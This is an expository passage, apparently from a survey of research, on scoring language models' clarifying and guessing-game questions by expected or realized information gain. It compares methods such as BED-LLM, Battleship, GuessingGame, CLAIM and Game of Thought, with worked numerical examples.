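The answer to the question about Antarctica is "no" for everyone on the list, and the user has in effect already answered the one about the 19th century. The question about artists scores low partly because it splits the names unevenly. It also loses most of its 0.56 bits because the answer is often uncertain even when the name is known, as expected with a word as vague as "artist". "European?" scores higher than the question about metal for the reason given in the previous section, so the asker asks the user that question, adds the reply to the conversation and starts again with a new list.

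The asker only needs to rank the questions correctly, so fifteen names may be enough even though they are a tiny sample of all famous people. Choudhury and colleagues varied the number of names in one turn of a game in which the hidden person was the actress Saoirse Ronan. Five candidate questions ranked in the same order with 10 names as with 85, although their scores took more names to settle. This single turn shows that a small sample can be enough, but not how often it is. The sample size also limits the scores. In the film experiments, the asker aimed for at least five descriptions of a user's taste. With exactly five, no question can score above log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, however much it would reveal about a real person.

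The calculation also takes time. With one mid-sized model, 100 games about animals took about two and a half hours with BED-LLM and 26 minutes when the model simply wrote its next question.

### When a hypothesis does not fix the answer

Many earlier methods assume that each hypothesis allows only one answer. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga et al., 2025) samples 20 animals, has a model answer each candidate question about each animal, and counts the replies. If 12 replies are "yes" and 8 are "no", the score is the entropy of a 60/40 split, or 0.971 bits. Because each animal is assumed to allow only one answer, the entropy of the answer equals EIG, as in the lunch example.

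The assumption fails when the hypothesis doesn't determine the answer. Suppose the asker is considering four names, and the model puts the probability that the person prefers thrash metal at 55% for two of them and 45% for the other two. A method that records only the more likely answer for each name gets two "yes" and two "no" answers and gives the question a perfect score of 1 bit, while the BED-LLM estimate is 0.007 bits. In the table above, scoring by the entropy of the answer alone would put the question about metal second, well ahead of the one about artists.

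Choudhury and colleagues point out that ignoring the second term of the formula saves no computation, because both terms use the same answer probabilities.

Kobalczyk and colleagues acknowledge that people give wrong answers or say "I don't know". They leave such answers out for simplicity, and suggest that other methods could penalize questions whose answers would stay uncertain even if the hypothesis were known. Such a penalty would serve the same purpose as the second term.

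For computer programs, however, the assumption is accurate. In another experiment by Kobalczyk and colleagues, the hypotheses are programs that might be what the user wants, and a question is a test input for which the user states the correct output. The asker runs each program on the input, so it doesn't need a language model to predict the answers. In their example, the user asks for a function that searches for an item in a list, and there are four candidate programs. One returns true or false. Two return the item's position, but if the item is missing, one of them returns an empty value and the other stops with an error. The last returns a list of all matching positions. If the four are equally likely, a test in which the item is present can't separate the two programs that return a position, so its EIG is 1.5 bits. A test in which the item is missing separates all four and scores 2 bits.

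### Hypothesis first or answer first

The two EIG formulas in the previous section give the same value because p(h) p(a | h) and p(a) p(h | a) both equal the probability that h is true and the user answers a.

The joint probability of a person and an answer should be the same whichever is predicted first, but a language model's probabilities don't have to satisfy this rule, because each comes from a separate prompt. Suppose the only candidates are Vincent van Gogh and Barack Obama. When prompted for a name, the model gives "van Gogh" a probability of 60%, and it always classes van Gogh as European and Obama as not. The joint probability of "van Gogh" and "yes" is then 60%. When asked whether the hidden person is European, without a name in the prompt, the model might give "yes" a probability of 50%. Even if it always names van Gogh after a "yes", the joint probability is then 50%. The two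 orders give different joint distributions, and the expected information gain (EIG) depends on which one the developer uses.

Choudhury and colleagues start from the hypothesis. They argue that the developer should choose an approach based on which conditional distribution the model can supply reliably. Both approaches need samples of one quantity and exact probabilities for the other, and models are better at writing plausible text than at giving meaningful probabilities for long text. A yes-or-no answer has two possible values, so its entropy is easy to calculate and interpret, whereas a paragraph about someone's taste in films can be worded in so many ways that its entropy mostly measures uncertainty about wording. Starting from the answer makes more sense when the hypotheses are few and simple but users reply in free text.

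Starting from the answer also makes the asker's current belief depend on which question it is considering, when merely considering a question shouldn't change what it believes. To recover the probability of van Gogh, the asker has to average over the answers to some question, and "European?" may give a different average from "An artist?" The approach is also slow, because the model has to calculate probabilities for whole hypotheses. It took 41 hours to play the 100 animal games that BED-LLM played in two and a half hours.

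A developer can also go wrong by mixing the two approaches, taking the entropy of the answer from the model's direct prediction and the remaining entropy from the sampled hypotheses. For example, if the model directly predicts "yes" with 99% probability, the entropy of the answer is 0.08 bits. If the sampled names leave 0.17 bits on average, the score is −0.09 bits. True EIG can't be negative, so this score doesn't measure expected information.

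What counts as a hypothesis matters under either approach. Two programs with different code can do the same thing, so an asker that treats each program as a separate hypothesis may look for information that makes no difference to the user. Choudhury and colleagues suggest using the program's output as the hypothesis instead. This has the same effect as merging the customers who want the same dish in the lunch example.

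### Questions turned into programs

Grand and colleagues use a language model in the game Battleship only to write questions and translate them into code. A player called the Captain searches for four hidden ships on an 8-by-8 grid and can put questions to a partner who sees the whole board. Each hypothesis is a complete board. There are roughly a billion valid boards, so a program samples some that fit the squares revealed so far. The language model turns each question into a short Python function that takes a board and returns true or false. Running the function on every sampled board gives the probability that the true answer is "yes".

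Suppose "Is there a ship in row A?" is true on 30% of the boards, counted by weight. Grand and colleagues assume that 10% of replies are wrong, so the Captain expects to hear "yes" 34% of the time. The formula for wrong answers in the previous section gives an EIG of 0.925 − 0.469 = 0.456 bits. If the reply is "yes", the Captain multiplies the weight of each board where the function returns true by 0.9 and the weight of every other board by 0.1, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The boards with a ship in row A now have 79% of the weight, up from 30%. The other boards keep some weight because the reply may have been wrong.

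This is a proper Bayesian update, and anyone can read the function to see how the question was interpreted. But translation removes a question's vagueness without measuring it. Grand and colleagues collected 931 yes-or-no questions from human players and found that the board alone was enough to answer only 59%. Most of the others depended on earlier moves or questions, while 5% were vague and 4% were ambiguous. When one Captain asked "Is red close to green?", the partner said no, but the researchers who later labelled the questions unanimously said yes. A Python function needs a fixed cutoff for "close", which makes the answer look certain for every board.

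The assumed error rate doesn't correct for this because it is the same for all questions. Subtracting 0.469 bits from every score leaves their order unchanged, so the highest-scoring question is always the one whose probability of "yes" is closest to 50%. "Is red close to green?" receives no larger penalty for its vagueness than a question about a single square. Grand and colleagues suggest estimating a separate error rate for each partner, which would account for careless partners but not for vague questions. A separate error rate for each question would account for vagueness, and BED-LLM's answer probabilities in effect provide one.

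The method also needs a program that can generate possible worlds. Grand and colleagues could write one by hand because the rules of Battleship are simple. They propose learning such programs for other settings, but no simple set of rules generates all the reasons a person might plan a trip.

### Scoring open-ended replies

BED-LLM and Battleship both calculate expected gain by averaging over the possible answers, so they restrict the user to a few fixed ones. A question such as "What material is it made of?" has no short list of possible replies, so *GuessingGame* (Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues, 2025) calculates realized gain after the reply arrives. In its game, one model has to identify an everyday object by asking another model free-form questions.

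One of the two proposed scores uses a belief over concepts, such as "metal" or "kitchen appliance", instead of objects. After each reply, a separate model called the Interpreter lists relevant concepts and gives each a rating r between −1 and 1 for how strongly the reply supports it. If r is negative, the concept is replaced by its opposite and r becomes positive, so −0.8 for "plastic" becomes 0.8 for "not plastic". A concept already in the belief has its probability multiplied by eʳ, a new concept enters with weight eʳ, and the weights are then rescaled to add to 1. The realized gain is the KL divergence between the old belief and the new one.

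In an example from the paper, the Interpreter reads the reply "It's shiny and metallic" and scores "metal" at 0.9, "steel" at 0.7 and "aluminum" at 0.6. If this is the first reply of the game, the three concepts get probabilities of 39%, 32% and 29%. These probabilities add up to 100% even though an object can be both metal and steel, so they aren't the chances that each concept is true of the object. For example, evidence that the object is a kitchen appliance lowers the probability of "metal".

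The formula also gives a larger gain when a reply introduces a new concept. KL divergence compares each new probability with the old one, and a concept that wasn't in the belief before has an old probability of zero, which would make the result infinite. Hutson and colleagues therefore replace the zero with 10⁻¹². If the next reply supports "steel" again with a score of 0.9, the belief in steel rises from 32% to 54% and the gain is 0.14 bits. If the reply instead introduces "kitchen appliance" with the same score, the gain is about 27 bits. Nearly all of that comes from the choice of 10⁻¹², and using 10⁻⁶ would roughly halve it. The score is therefore closer to a measure of new subject matter than of reduced uncertainty about the object. That can still be useful, since a player who keeps asking about the same thing learns little, but the result isn't comparable with bits from BED-LLM.

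The other score uses ConceptNet, a public database of common-sense facts such as "a knife is used for cutting". The method starts with all the objects in the database. It converts the reply and every concept into vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar. It selects the concepts whose vectors are close enough to the reply's, then keeps each object that has a recorded link to at least one of them. If this reduces 800 objects to 100, the gain is log₂ (800/100) = 3 bits.

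This score equals the fall in entropy when all objects are equally likely, and it can't be negative because the set of objects never grows. However, the rule for keeping objects is too loose. If a reply matches both "metal" and "sharp", the method keeps every object that is metal or sharp, even though the reply implies that the object is both. A more detailed reply can therefore leave more objects and lower the score. The method also permanently removes an object if ConceptNet doesn't record the relevant fact, and Hutson and colleagues warn that ConceptNet's coverage is thin for unusual objects and those with several uses.

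Both scores need only a transcript, so a grader can apply them to any model's questions, or to people's, after the game is over. However, luck affects the grade. In the lunch example, the same question about nuts has a realized gain of 2 bits if the customer says "yes" and 0.415 bits if the customer says "no". Averaging over many games reduces this effect, but a single realized gain is weak evidence of how good a question is.

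### Clusters of final answers

*CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) gives the user's request to five different language models, groups the responses by meaning, and calculates the entropy of the groups, so it doesn't need a list of intents. This assumes that models tend to agree when a request is clear and to diverge when something is missing. If two models respond one way, two another way and one a third way, the entropy is 1.52 bits, or 1.05 with the natural logarithms the paper uses.

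One of the five models writes three candidate clarifying questions and a simulated user's reply to each. For each question, all five models respond again with the question and reply added to the request, and the score is the fall in entropy. If four models now agree and one differs, the entropy is 0.72 bits and the score is 0.80 bits. Yang and colleagues use the question with the highest score as a training example for a smaller model, which later asks questions without any of these calculations.

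The score is called "information gain". It is the realized gain for one invented reply, not an average over the possible replies, although it resembles an estimate made before the user replies. If the simulated customer in the lunch example had a nut allergy, the question about nuts would score far higher than it does on average. Sampling several replies and averaging the results would bring the score closer to EIG but require more calls to language models. Scoring three questions already takes up to 25 calls for each request, which is practical when preparing training data but slow in a live conversation.

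The score is also coarse. Five responses can be divided into groups by size in only seven ways, so the entropy can take only seven values, and different questions will often tie.

Models can also disagree for reasons the user can't resolve. Kobalczyk and colleagues distinguish the ambiguity of a task from a model's own uncertainty about how to solve it. Five models may give five answers to a clear but difficult physics problem, and no question to the user would show which is right. Models may also agree because they all assume the same default, although the user never stated the requirement. Yang and colleagues therefore use another model to judge whether essential information is missing. Its judgment conflicted with the entropy-based one for 52% of the requests in their training data, and they used a further model to decide those cases.

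| Method | Hypotheses | Source of the belief | Source of the answers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BED-LLM | Sampled names or descriptions | Equal weights after filtering | Model's answer probabilities | Expected |
| Kobalczyk and colleagues | Sampled animals or programs | Equal weights after filtering | One fixed answer per hypothesis | Expected |
| Battleship | Sampled boards | Bayesian weights | Python function plus a fixed error rate | Expected |
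| GuessingGame, concepts | Concepts mentioned so far | Interpreter's scores | Actual reply | Realized |
| GuessingGame, ConceptNet | Objects in the database | Equal weights after filtering | Actual reply | Realized |
| CLAIM | Groups of similar responses | Share of five models | One simulated reply | Realized, for that reply |

### Missing hypotheses and overconfident beliefs

A useful question can score zero if the sample leaves out the true answer. For example, if all 15 sampled celebrities are entertainers and the hidden person is a politician, "Is this person a politician?" would score zero. A varied sample reduces this risk. The risk is also lower because questions about broad features usually divide the unsampled cases too. Kobalczyk and colleagues checked this with a separate list of 500 animals. Questions chosen using a sample of 20 animals ruled out more of the 500 than questions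 the model chose by itself, so the small sample was a reasonable guide.

Prompting for variety helps most when the sample is small. Kobalczyk and colleagues scored 330 questions with and without an instruction to list diverse and representative animals. The instruction raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.57 with 10 animals, but only from 0.58 to 0.60 with 30.

Filtering can also remove the correct name. Suppose the model has a 2% chance of wrongly rejecting it each time it checks the name against a new answer. Over 20 independent checks, the chance of losing the name is 33%. BED-LLM creates new names each turn, so it can recover a lost name, but if the model gets a fact about the person wrong, it will probably reject the name every time. Lowering the threshold of 0.2 would make this less likely but would also let through more wrong names.

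Language models also tend to put too much probability on a few famous examples. Choudhury and colleagues asked a model 200 separate times for a person who fitted two earlier answers, and most of the replies were a handful of names such as Vincent van Gogh. An asker that used these frequencies as its belief would undervalue every question, because EIG can't exceed the entropy of the belief. If one of four names has 97% of the probability and the other three have 1% each, no question can score more than 0.24 bits, and the asker may stop asking while it is still wrong.

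This is why BED-LLM gives every remaining hypothesis the same weight. In a guessing game, Kobalczyk and colleagues found that equal weights led to clearly better questions than the model's own probabilities did. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which are now old, so the result may differ for current models.

Equal weights are still a crude belief. They treat an aye-aye as being as likely as a dog, although most players would think of a dog first. They also depend on how finely the model divides the possibilities. If it lists ten species of parrot and one mammal, equal weights give a 10/11 probability that the animal is a bird. Real users often have ordinary needs, so ignoring how common each possibility is could waste questions on unlikely cases.

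### Do language models update their beliefs coherently?

An asker could skip the filtering, leave the earlier answers in the prompt, and rely on the model to take them into account. Choudhury and colleagues give an example of this failing with GPT-4o-mini. After being told that the hidden person was male and often associated with civil rights or social justice, the model listed 15 candidates, including Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. After the answer about sex, a Bayesian asker would have given both women a probability near zero.

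Kobalczyk and colleagues counted how many proposed animals contradicted an earlier answer and found that the number rose with each round, so filtering mattered more later in the game. Choudhury and colleagues saw the same trend with GPT-4o, along with growing overconfidence, and suggest two causes. First, good questions each cover a different topic, so the model must combine many unrelated facts. Second, examples in a prompt may help mainly by drawing out something the model learned in training, and the training can't contain a particular user's private tastes.

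They also cite *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024), by Falck, Wang and Holmes, as evidence that models don't treat text in a prompt as a Bayesian would treat data. That paper uses martingales, which are sequences whose expected next value equals the current one. Coherent beliefs have this property because the possible posteriors average to the prior, as the previous section explained. An asker whose confidence in one hypothesis rises on average, whatever the user says, is not updating coherently.

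This matters for EIG because the formula predicts how much uncertainty will remain after a Bayesian update. If the asker updates in some other way, it may not obtain the predicted gain. BED-LLM falls between a Bayesian update and relying on the prompt alone, since it draws new hypotheses from the model and then removes those that conflict with the answers. Choudhury and colleagues argue that filtering hypotheses and keeping earlier names bring it closer to a Bayesian update. For an asker that relies on the prompt alone, a score that starts from the answer would match its behaviour better, provided that the hypotheses are simple enough for their entropy to be meaningful.

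A grader who only wants to judge the question can avoid part of this problem by keeping a belief separate from the asker's. Battleship's weighted boards and GuessingGame's concepts both work without access to the asker's beliefs. Hutson and colleagues point out that their score therefore doesn't show whether the asker has coherent beliefs. A model could earn a high score for a question and then ignore the reply.

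### Dependence on the scoring model

Even a grader with a separate belief usually relies on a model to supply it. In GuessingGame, if the Interpreter misreads an answer, the belief changes as if the answerer had said something different. Hutson and colleagues recommend testing other interpreters, combining several, or comparing their scores with relevance ratings from people. In BED-LLM, the model predicts the user's answers, and a real user may answer differently. Tests can hide this error if the same model plays both asker and answerer, because the model is then predicting its own replies. Choudhury and colleagues also ran games with two different models, and BED-LLM kept its advantage over simpler methods, but both players were still language models.

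The measured uncertainty depends on which models' responses the grader collects, because a single model tends to repeat one interpretation where a group of models would offer several. In CLAIM, Yang and colleagues measured disagreement between responses on CLAMBER, a benchmark in which half of the requests are labelled as needing clarification. When they sampled one model several times, 31% of the requests appeared to need clarification, compared with 61% when they sampled five models once each. On IN3, a benchmark of vague instructions, the figures were 34% and 73%, and 88% of the requests were labelled as needing clarification.

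## Do questions with high information gain win guessing games?

In Twenty Questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. These questions are easier to grade than clarifying questions because the researcher can check the final guess against the hidden object. The answers are also short, so a program can work out which objects each one rules out. A perfect yes-or-no question splits the remaining possibilities in half and gains 1 bit, so every question has the same maximum score. Twenty perfect questions could single out one object among about a million.

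The asker in Twenty Questions also has only one goal, naming the object, so ruling out any wrong object helps. In the lunch example, "Eating in or taking away?" halved the possible customers without helping the assistant choose a dish. If high information gain doesn't help a player win Twenty Questions, it is unlikely to help an assistant whose user cares about only some of the facts.

### Gain per question and the length of a game

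A player who gains more information per question should need fewer questions. This can be true by arithmetic, though researchers often report it as a finding. *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira, 2026) tests models on "Guess My City", a game in which they try to identify one of the world's 40 most populous cities. One model asks yes-or-no questions, another answers them, and a third removes the cities that no longer fit. Each asker played 120 games, three for every city, with a limit of 30 questions per game. The score is realized gain, calculated as if all remaining cities were equally likely, so a game starts with log₂ 40 = 5.32 bits of uncertainty.

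In some games the asker could see the remaining cities, and in others it saw only the earlier questions and answers. The table gives the results for two Qwen3 models with and without reasoning (writing out a chain of thought before asking). The larger model's reasoning and non-reasoning versions were trained separately.

| Asker | Reasoning | Sees the cities | Games won | Questions per game | Bits per question | Total bits |
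|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Yes | Yes | 100% | 7.1 | 0.78 | 5.32 |
| Qwen3-30B | No | Yes | 100% | 8.0 | 0.70 | 5.32 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | Yes | 100% | 8.9 | 0.65 | 5.32 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | Yes | 77% | 16.0 | 0.42 | 4.80 |
| Qwen3-30B | Yes | No | 93% | 14.9 | 0.42 | 5.11 |
| Qwen3-30B | No | No | 10% | 29.1 | 0.14 | 3.81 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | No | 94% | 15.8 | 0.41 | 5.32 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | No | 8% | 29.6 | 0.17 | 4.95 |

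Reasoning helped both models, especially when they couldn't see the list of cities. It wasn't essential, since Llama-3.1-8B won 81% of games without reasoning or the list. The figures for gain per question add little to the figures for game length, because every won game ends with one city and so has the same total gain, 5.32 bits. Dividing 5.32 by 7.1 questions gives 0.75 bits per question, close to the reported 0.78.

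The same problem affects the best-known evidence that information gain predicts success. In GuessingGame, Hutson and colleagues had Llama-3.3 70B identify 858 everyday objects, asking up to 50 free-form questions about each. Games were 43% shorter when the realized gain was one standard deviation higher on their concept-based score, and 19% shorter when it was one standard deviation higher on the score that uses ConceptNet. The rank correlation between a game's average concept gain and its length was −0.63, where −1 would mean that a higher average always went with a shorter game.

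Averaging can produce such a correlation even if the questions in short games are no better. Suppose that in every game the first three questions gain 20, 10 and 5 units and every later question gains 1. A game that ends after 5 questions has an average gain of 7.4, and one that ends after 20 has an average of 2.6. The correlation between average gain and length is −1, even though the questions at each turn are equally good. GuessingGame probably has some of this pattern, because early replies introduce many new concepts and the concept score gives a very large gain for each one. An easy object can also make a game short and its average gain high. The 43% figure appears to use each game's average gain too, so it has the same weakness.

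Averaging doesn't fully explain the correlation, which also depends on how the score treats unlikely concepts. Hutson and colleagues tried several cutoffs for dropping these concepts on a separate set of 40 games. The correlation was −0.78 at the cutoff they adopted, −0.10 at the next one and +0.45 at the highest. Averaging alone would not make the correlation change sign like this. However, they chose the cutoff because it gave a strong negative correlation, so the later result shows that the score can be tuned to track game length, not that every reasonable version of it would. The ConceptNet score is also sensitive to the cutoff for matching replies to concepts. Of seven cutoffs, only the adopted one had a significant effect on game length.

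Four people, including two of the study's authors, also played 40 games each. The correlations were −0.95 for the authors and −0.90 for the two volunteers. Hutson and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that the score measures informativeness in general. But one would also expect correlations this close to −1 if total gain varied little from game to game. A better test would use the gain from the first few questions to predict how many more the player needs, or compare different questions at the same point in a game.

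### Forcing a model to ask differently

Experiments that change the questions a model asks give stronger evidence than correlations. Hutson and colleagues noticed that Llama often kept asking near-copies of one question, such as whether the object was made in Ohio, then New York, then Germany. About 14% of its questions were of this kind. Forbidding two questions of the same type in a row raised its success rate from 39.4% to 80.0%. Telling it to ask only open-ended questions, apart from direct guesses, raised the rate to 97.4%, and won games took 8.3 questions on average instead of 23.3. The same instruction raised GPT-4o's success rate from 64.1% to 98.5% and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's from 74.1% to 87.3%.

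Information theory explains part of this improvement. "What material is it made of?" has many possible answers, so the answer can provide more than 1 bit of information, while the answer to "Is it metal?" can provide at most 1 bit. With 858 equally likely objects, identifying the object with yes-or-no questions takes at least about 9.7 questions on average. The open-ended games that Llama won were shorter than that. Without the instruction, only 5.9% of Llama's questions were open-ended.

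The experiment is weaker evidence for the scores themselves. Open-ended questions averaged only about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than yes-or-no questions on the concept score and almost the same on the ConceptNet score, so neither score predicted so large an improvement. The instruction also changes the answers. Another copy of Llama, which knew the object, answered the questions. When asked what the object was for, it could describe it so fully that the asker could guess it. The improvement may therefore come more from the helpful answers than from the questions. Open-ended questions would also take a real user more effort to answer.

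Restricting the asker to one type of question allows a more direct comparison. In these games, Llama could always make direct guesses. It won 35.8% of games when it could ask only about physical attributes, 31.0% when limited to function, and 18.4% when limited to location. In ordinary games, the concept score ranked the three types in the same order, but the ConceptNet score ranked location above function. This supports the concept score, although a random ordering of the three types would match one time in six.

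### Choosing questions by EIG in Battleship

Grand and colleagues tested EIG more directly by using it to choose the questions. In their version of Battleship, the model wrote up to ten candidate questions and a program picked the one with the highest EIG. They ran each strategy for 54 games on 18 boards, with up to 15 questions and 40 shots per game. GPT-5 answered the questions in every game, which kept answer quality constant. On the same boards, 42 people played 126 games. A targeting score from 0 to 1 combines the share of shots that hit a ship with the share of ship squares found.

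A question is redundant if the player can already work out the answer from what they know. Such a question has an expected information gain (EIG) of zero. Choosing questions by EIG cut the share of redundant questions from 18.5% to 0.2% for Llama-4-Scout and from 14.6% to 1.2% for GPT-4o. Average EIG rose to about 90% of the 0.531-bit maximum. But the targeting score rose by only 0.026 for Llama-4-Scout and 0.021 for GPT-4o. GPT-5 did not benefit significantly. The EIG of its own questions was already close to the maximum, and almost none were redundant.

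The results look different when a program also chooses the shots, firing at the square most likely to contain a ship given the answers so far. The EIG column in the table comes from games where the model chose its own shots.

| Who chose the question | EIG per question (bits) | Targeting score, model's shots | Targeting score, program's shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no questions) | – | – | 0.614 |
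| Llama-4-Scout | 0.242 | 0.367 | 0.685 |
| Llama-4-Scout, then EIG | 0.469 | 0.393 | 0.741 |
| GPT-4o | 0.296 | 0.450 | 0.727 |
| GPT-4o, then EIG | 0.476 | 0.471 | 0.753 |
| GPT-5 | 0.470 | 0.716 | 0.708 |
| GPT-5, then EIG | 0.499 | 0.698 | 0.722 |

The same program chooses every shot in the last column, so the differences in score there come from the questions. Llama-4-Scout's own questions raise the score by 0.071 over asking no questions, and questions chosen by EIG raise it by 0.127. When Llama-4-Scout chooses the shots itself, it gets less than half of this extra benefit and scores far below the program that asks nothing. Its main weakness is therefore in working out what the answers imply about the board, rather than in its questions.

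Comparing final scores can also make useful questions look worthless. People asked an average of 8.2 questions per game and scored 0.615, almost exactly the same as the program that asks none. Their questions were useful, since pairs who asked more tended to score higher, but the program made up for having no answers by calculating its shots more precisely.

The timing of questions matters too. The two weaker models used nearly all of their 15 questions, and Llama-4-Scout tended to ask them at the start of the game. People and GPT-5 used about eight and saved some for later, when they could ask about what their shots had revealed. A program that chose the questions, the shots and when to ask raised the targeting score to 0.764 for Llama-4-Scout and 0.782 for GPT-4o. With this help, both models beat GPT-5 in about two-thirds of comparisons on the same boards.

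Choosing questions by EIG had a larger effect in a version of Guess Who? than in Battleship. The player has eight questions and one guess to find a character among 100. The success rate rose from 30.0% to 45.0% for Llama-4-Scout and from 61.7% to 72.9% for GPT-4o. When a program also chose the guess, the rates rose to 72.4% and 90.0%. One likely reason is that all the information in Guess Who? comes from questions, whereas a Battleship player also learns from every shot. Each strategy was tested in only 60 games, so chance may explain part of the improvement from better questions alone.

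Pedrozo and colleagues extracted the questions that reasoning models considered before asking one, and calculated how much each would have gained. When the cities were hidden, the Qwen3 models considered about eight to ten questions per turn. They chose the one with the highest gain on only 19 to 25% of turns, and on average gained less than half as much as it would have. These figures exaggerate how often the models chose badly, because the calculation uses the true city, which the asker doesn't know. "Is it Lagos?" gains 5.32 bits at the start if the city is Lagos and 0.04 bits if it isn't, so its EIG is only 0.17 bits. Skipping it is a good choice even if the city turns out to be Lagos. When the asker could see the cities, the best questions the larger model considered gained 1.4 bits on average, more than the EIG of any yes-or-no question.

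### Asking well and using the answer

The gap between asking good questions and using the answers is widest in the last row of the "Guess My City" table. Without reasoning or seeing the cities, Qwen3-8B gained 4.95 of the 5.32 available bits, so the answers to its questions had nearly identified the city, but it won only 8% of its games.

The program and the model may have been considering different sets of possible cities. Suppose only one of the 40 cities is in Turkey. Once the model learns that the city is in Turkey, the program counts the search as finished, but a model that can't see the list still has every Turkish city to consider. The gain calculated from the list is therefore too high for the model. The instructions may also have contributed, because they told the asker to avoid questions that reveal the target, but the game ended only when the asker named the city. A model that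 took the instruction literally would never win. The instructions can't be the full explanation, because models that reasoned won more than 90% of games under the same instructions.

Huang and colleagues separated the two abilities in MT-InfoSeek, a set of tests that includes Twenty Questions. After each game, they calculated EIG from a list of candidate objects and divided it by the remaining entropy to get the share of the uncertainty each question was expected to remove. Models whose questions scored higher generally named the object more often, but models with similar scores differed substantially in accuracy. In the test mentioned in the first section, stronger models named the object more often from the same questions and answers, so part of this difference comes from how models use what they learn.

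Dividing by the remaining entropy gives the same split a higher score when fewer objects remain. A perfect split of 405 equally likely objects removes 1 of 8.66 bits, or 12% of the uncertainty, while a perfect split of two objects removes all of it. A player who narrows the possibilities quickly therefore has more chances to earn high scores. Because the average depends on how far the player gets as well as on how good its questions are, some of its correlation with accuracy may again come from the way the score is calculated.

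Wrong answers can't explain most of the failures. Huang and colleagues used two newer models to check the answers in 111 games, counting only questions to which both models gave the same definite answer. They found an error in one game, but the askers failed in 72% of the games. The check leaves out questions without a clear answer, and these became more common as the games went on. Early questions ruled out most objects, but later ones often failed to separate the similar objects that remained.

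An unclear answer can still give the asker information. If the answerer can't say whether the object is a living thing, a Christmas tree becomes more likely and a dog less likely. Several stronger models stayed accurate despite asking many questions that got unclear answers.

The order of the questions can also matter. MT-InfoSeek includes medical cases in which one finding determines what a doctor should ask next. For example, whether pelvic pain is acute or chronic changes the next examination. Models reached the right recommendation less often when they asked in the wrong order, even if they eventually collected every necessary fact. An asker that updates correctly would reach the same final belief from the same answers in any order. The lower accuracy may therefore come from the model's reasoning, but a model may also ask in the wrong order because it doesn't understand the condition.

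### Final sufficiency

Final sufficiency measures whether a model collected enough information, regardless of its final answer. To check this, Huang and colleagues use a program that finds every situation consistent with the rules of the problem, the facts given at the start and all the answers to the model's questions. If the target has the same value in all of these situations, its entropy is zero and the information is sufficient.

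QuestBench, the test that includes the problem about Janet's eggs, covers the simplest case, where each problem is missing exactly one fact and one question is enough. MT-InfoSeek extends this to problems that need up to four missing facts. The model asks for one fact at a time and must also decide when to stop. In the logic problems, the gene-regulation problems and the harder mathematics problems, the model chooses from a fixed list of facts, so a program can check exactly whether it has enough to solve the problem.

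Like VoI in the train ticket example, EIG about the target can miss questions that are useful only together. Suppose a lamp is on when exactly one of two switches is up, and each switch is equally likely to be up or down. Learning the position of either switch alone leaves the chance that the lamp is on at 50%, so the EIG about the lamp is 0 bits. Learning both positions provides 1 bit and settles whether the lamp is on. Measuring EIG about the switches instead would avoid this problem, but it would also give credit to questions about switches that don't affect the lamp.

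Each problem in these tests comes in several versions that start with the same facts but have different correct answers, so a model can't do well by always guessing the most likely answer. In the main experiments, the program that answers the model's questions picks whichever reply consistent with the hidden target leaves the most outcomes possible, so a model can't succeed because of a lucky early reply.

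Models usually noticed that something was missing from the logic problems, and said otherwise in only 0.6% of cases. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. Telling them the correct number helped only modestly, so they also had trouble finding the right facts. In the gene-regulation problems, Huang and colleagues repeated the test for four models with random and with helpful answers. Final sufficiency fell by 25 to 42 percentage points as the number of missing facts rose from one to four, so even helpful answers didn't make up for the questions that the models failed to ask.

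The first few questions predicted the result less well when more facts were missing. In logic problems with one missing fact, asking relevant questions in the first three turns correlated with having sufficient information at the end at 0.60. With three missing facts, that correlation was −0.05, while the correlation between final sufficiency and the number of turns rose from 0.19 to 0.66. For 12 of 14 models, runs that missed with the first question but asked for a necessary fact in the second came within 5 percentage points of runs that started correctly. Grading only the opening question is enough in QuestBench, but in a longer exchange it would therefore leave out most of what matters. Continuing to ask questions matters more, and models often stopped too soon.

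Final sufficiency is a single yes or no for a whole conversation, so it doesn't replace information gain. A model that found three of four facts scores the same as one that found none, and the score doesn't show which question helped most. Huang and colleagues don't report it for Twenty Questions or the medical cases because it requires exact rules, and in those tasks a language model interprets the questions.

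### Average and worst-case performance

EIG is an average over the possible answers, so a method that maximizes it can do well on most objects and badly on a few. In medicine, those few might include a dangerous disease. *Game of Thought* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) instead minimizes the number of questions needed for the hardest object. It treats the game as one against an opponent who chooses the object to make the search as long as possible.

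If the asker can use any question and the number of objects is a power of two, splitting the objects in half each time minimizes both the average and the worst-case number of questions. It identifies one of 128 objects in exactly seven questions. When natural questions don't produce even splits, the strategy with the lowest average can differ from the one with the lowest worst case.

Cui and colleagues give an example with the film *Oppenheimer*, Alan Turing and the film *A Beautiful Mind*. The available questions are whether the item is related to codes, whether it is a movie and whether it is a person. The answer to each question is "no" for exactly one item, so each question has an EIG of 0.918 bits. An asker that always starts with the same question needs two questions for two of the items, and an opponent who knows this will choose one of those two. If the asker picks its first question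 at random, it needs an average of 1.67 questions whichever item the opponent chooses. EIG can't measure this advantage because it scores individual questions, not the way an asker chooses among them.

Their method looks three questions ahead and calculates the probability of asking each candidate question. They compared it with Uncertainty of Thought, which also looks ahead but maximizes information gain, assuming all objects are equally likely. With GPT-4.1 writing the questions, identifying the hardest of 100 diseases took 12.2 questions instead of 13, and identifying the hardest of 59 car faults took 7.9 instead of 9. On average, the two methods performed similarly on the diseases. Because the new method chooses questions randomly, its figures are averages over ten games with the hardest object, and a single game could take longer.

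The difference was larger when some objects mattered more than others. Cui and colleagues had a model rate each disease's severity from 1 to 10 and multiplied the number of questions by that rating. The worst result with GPT-4.1 fell from 110.0 to 78.3. In two other weighted tests, looking further ahead improved the worst-case method but hardly changed the method that maximizes information gain, so the latter's weakness was its goal rather than a lack of planning.

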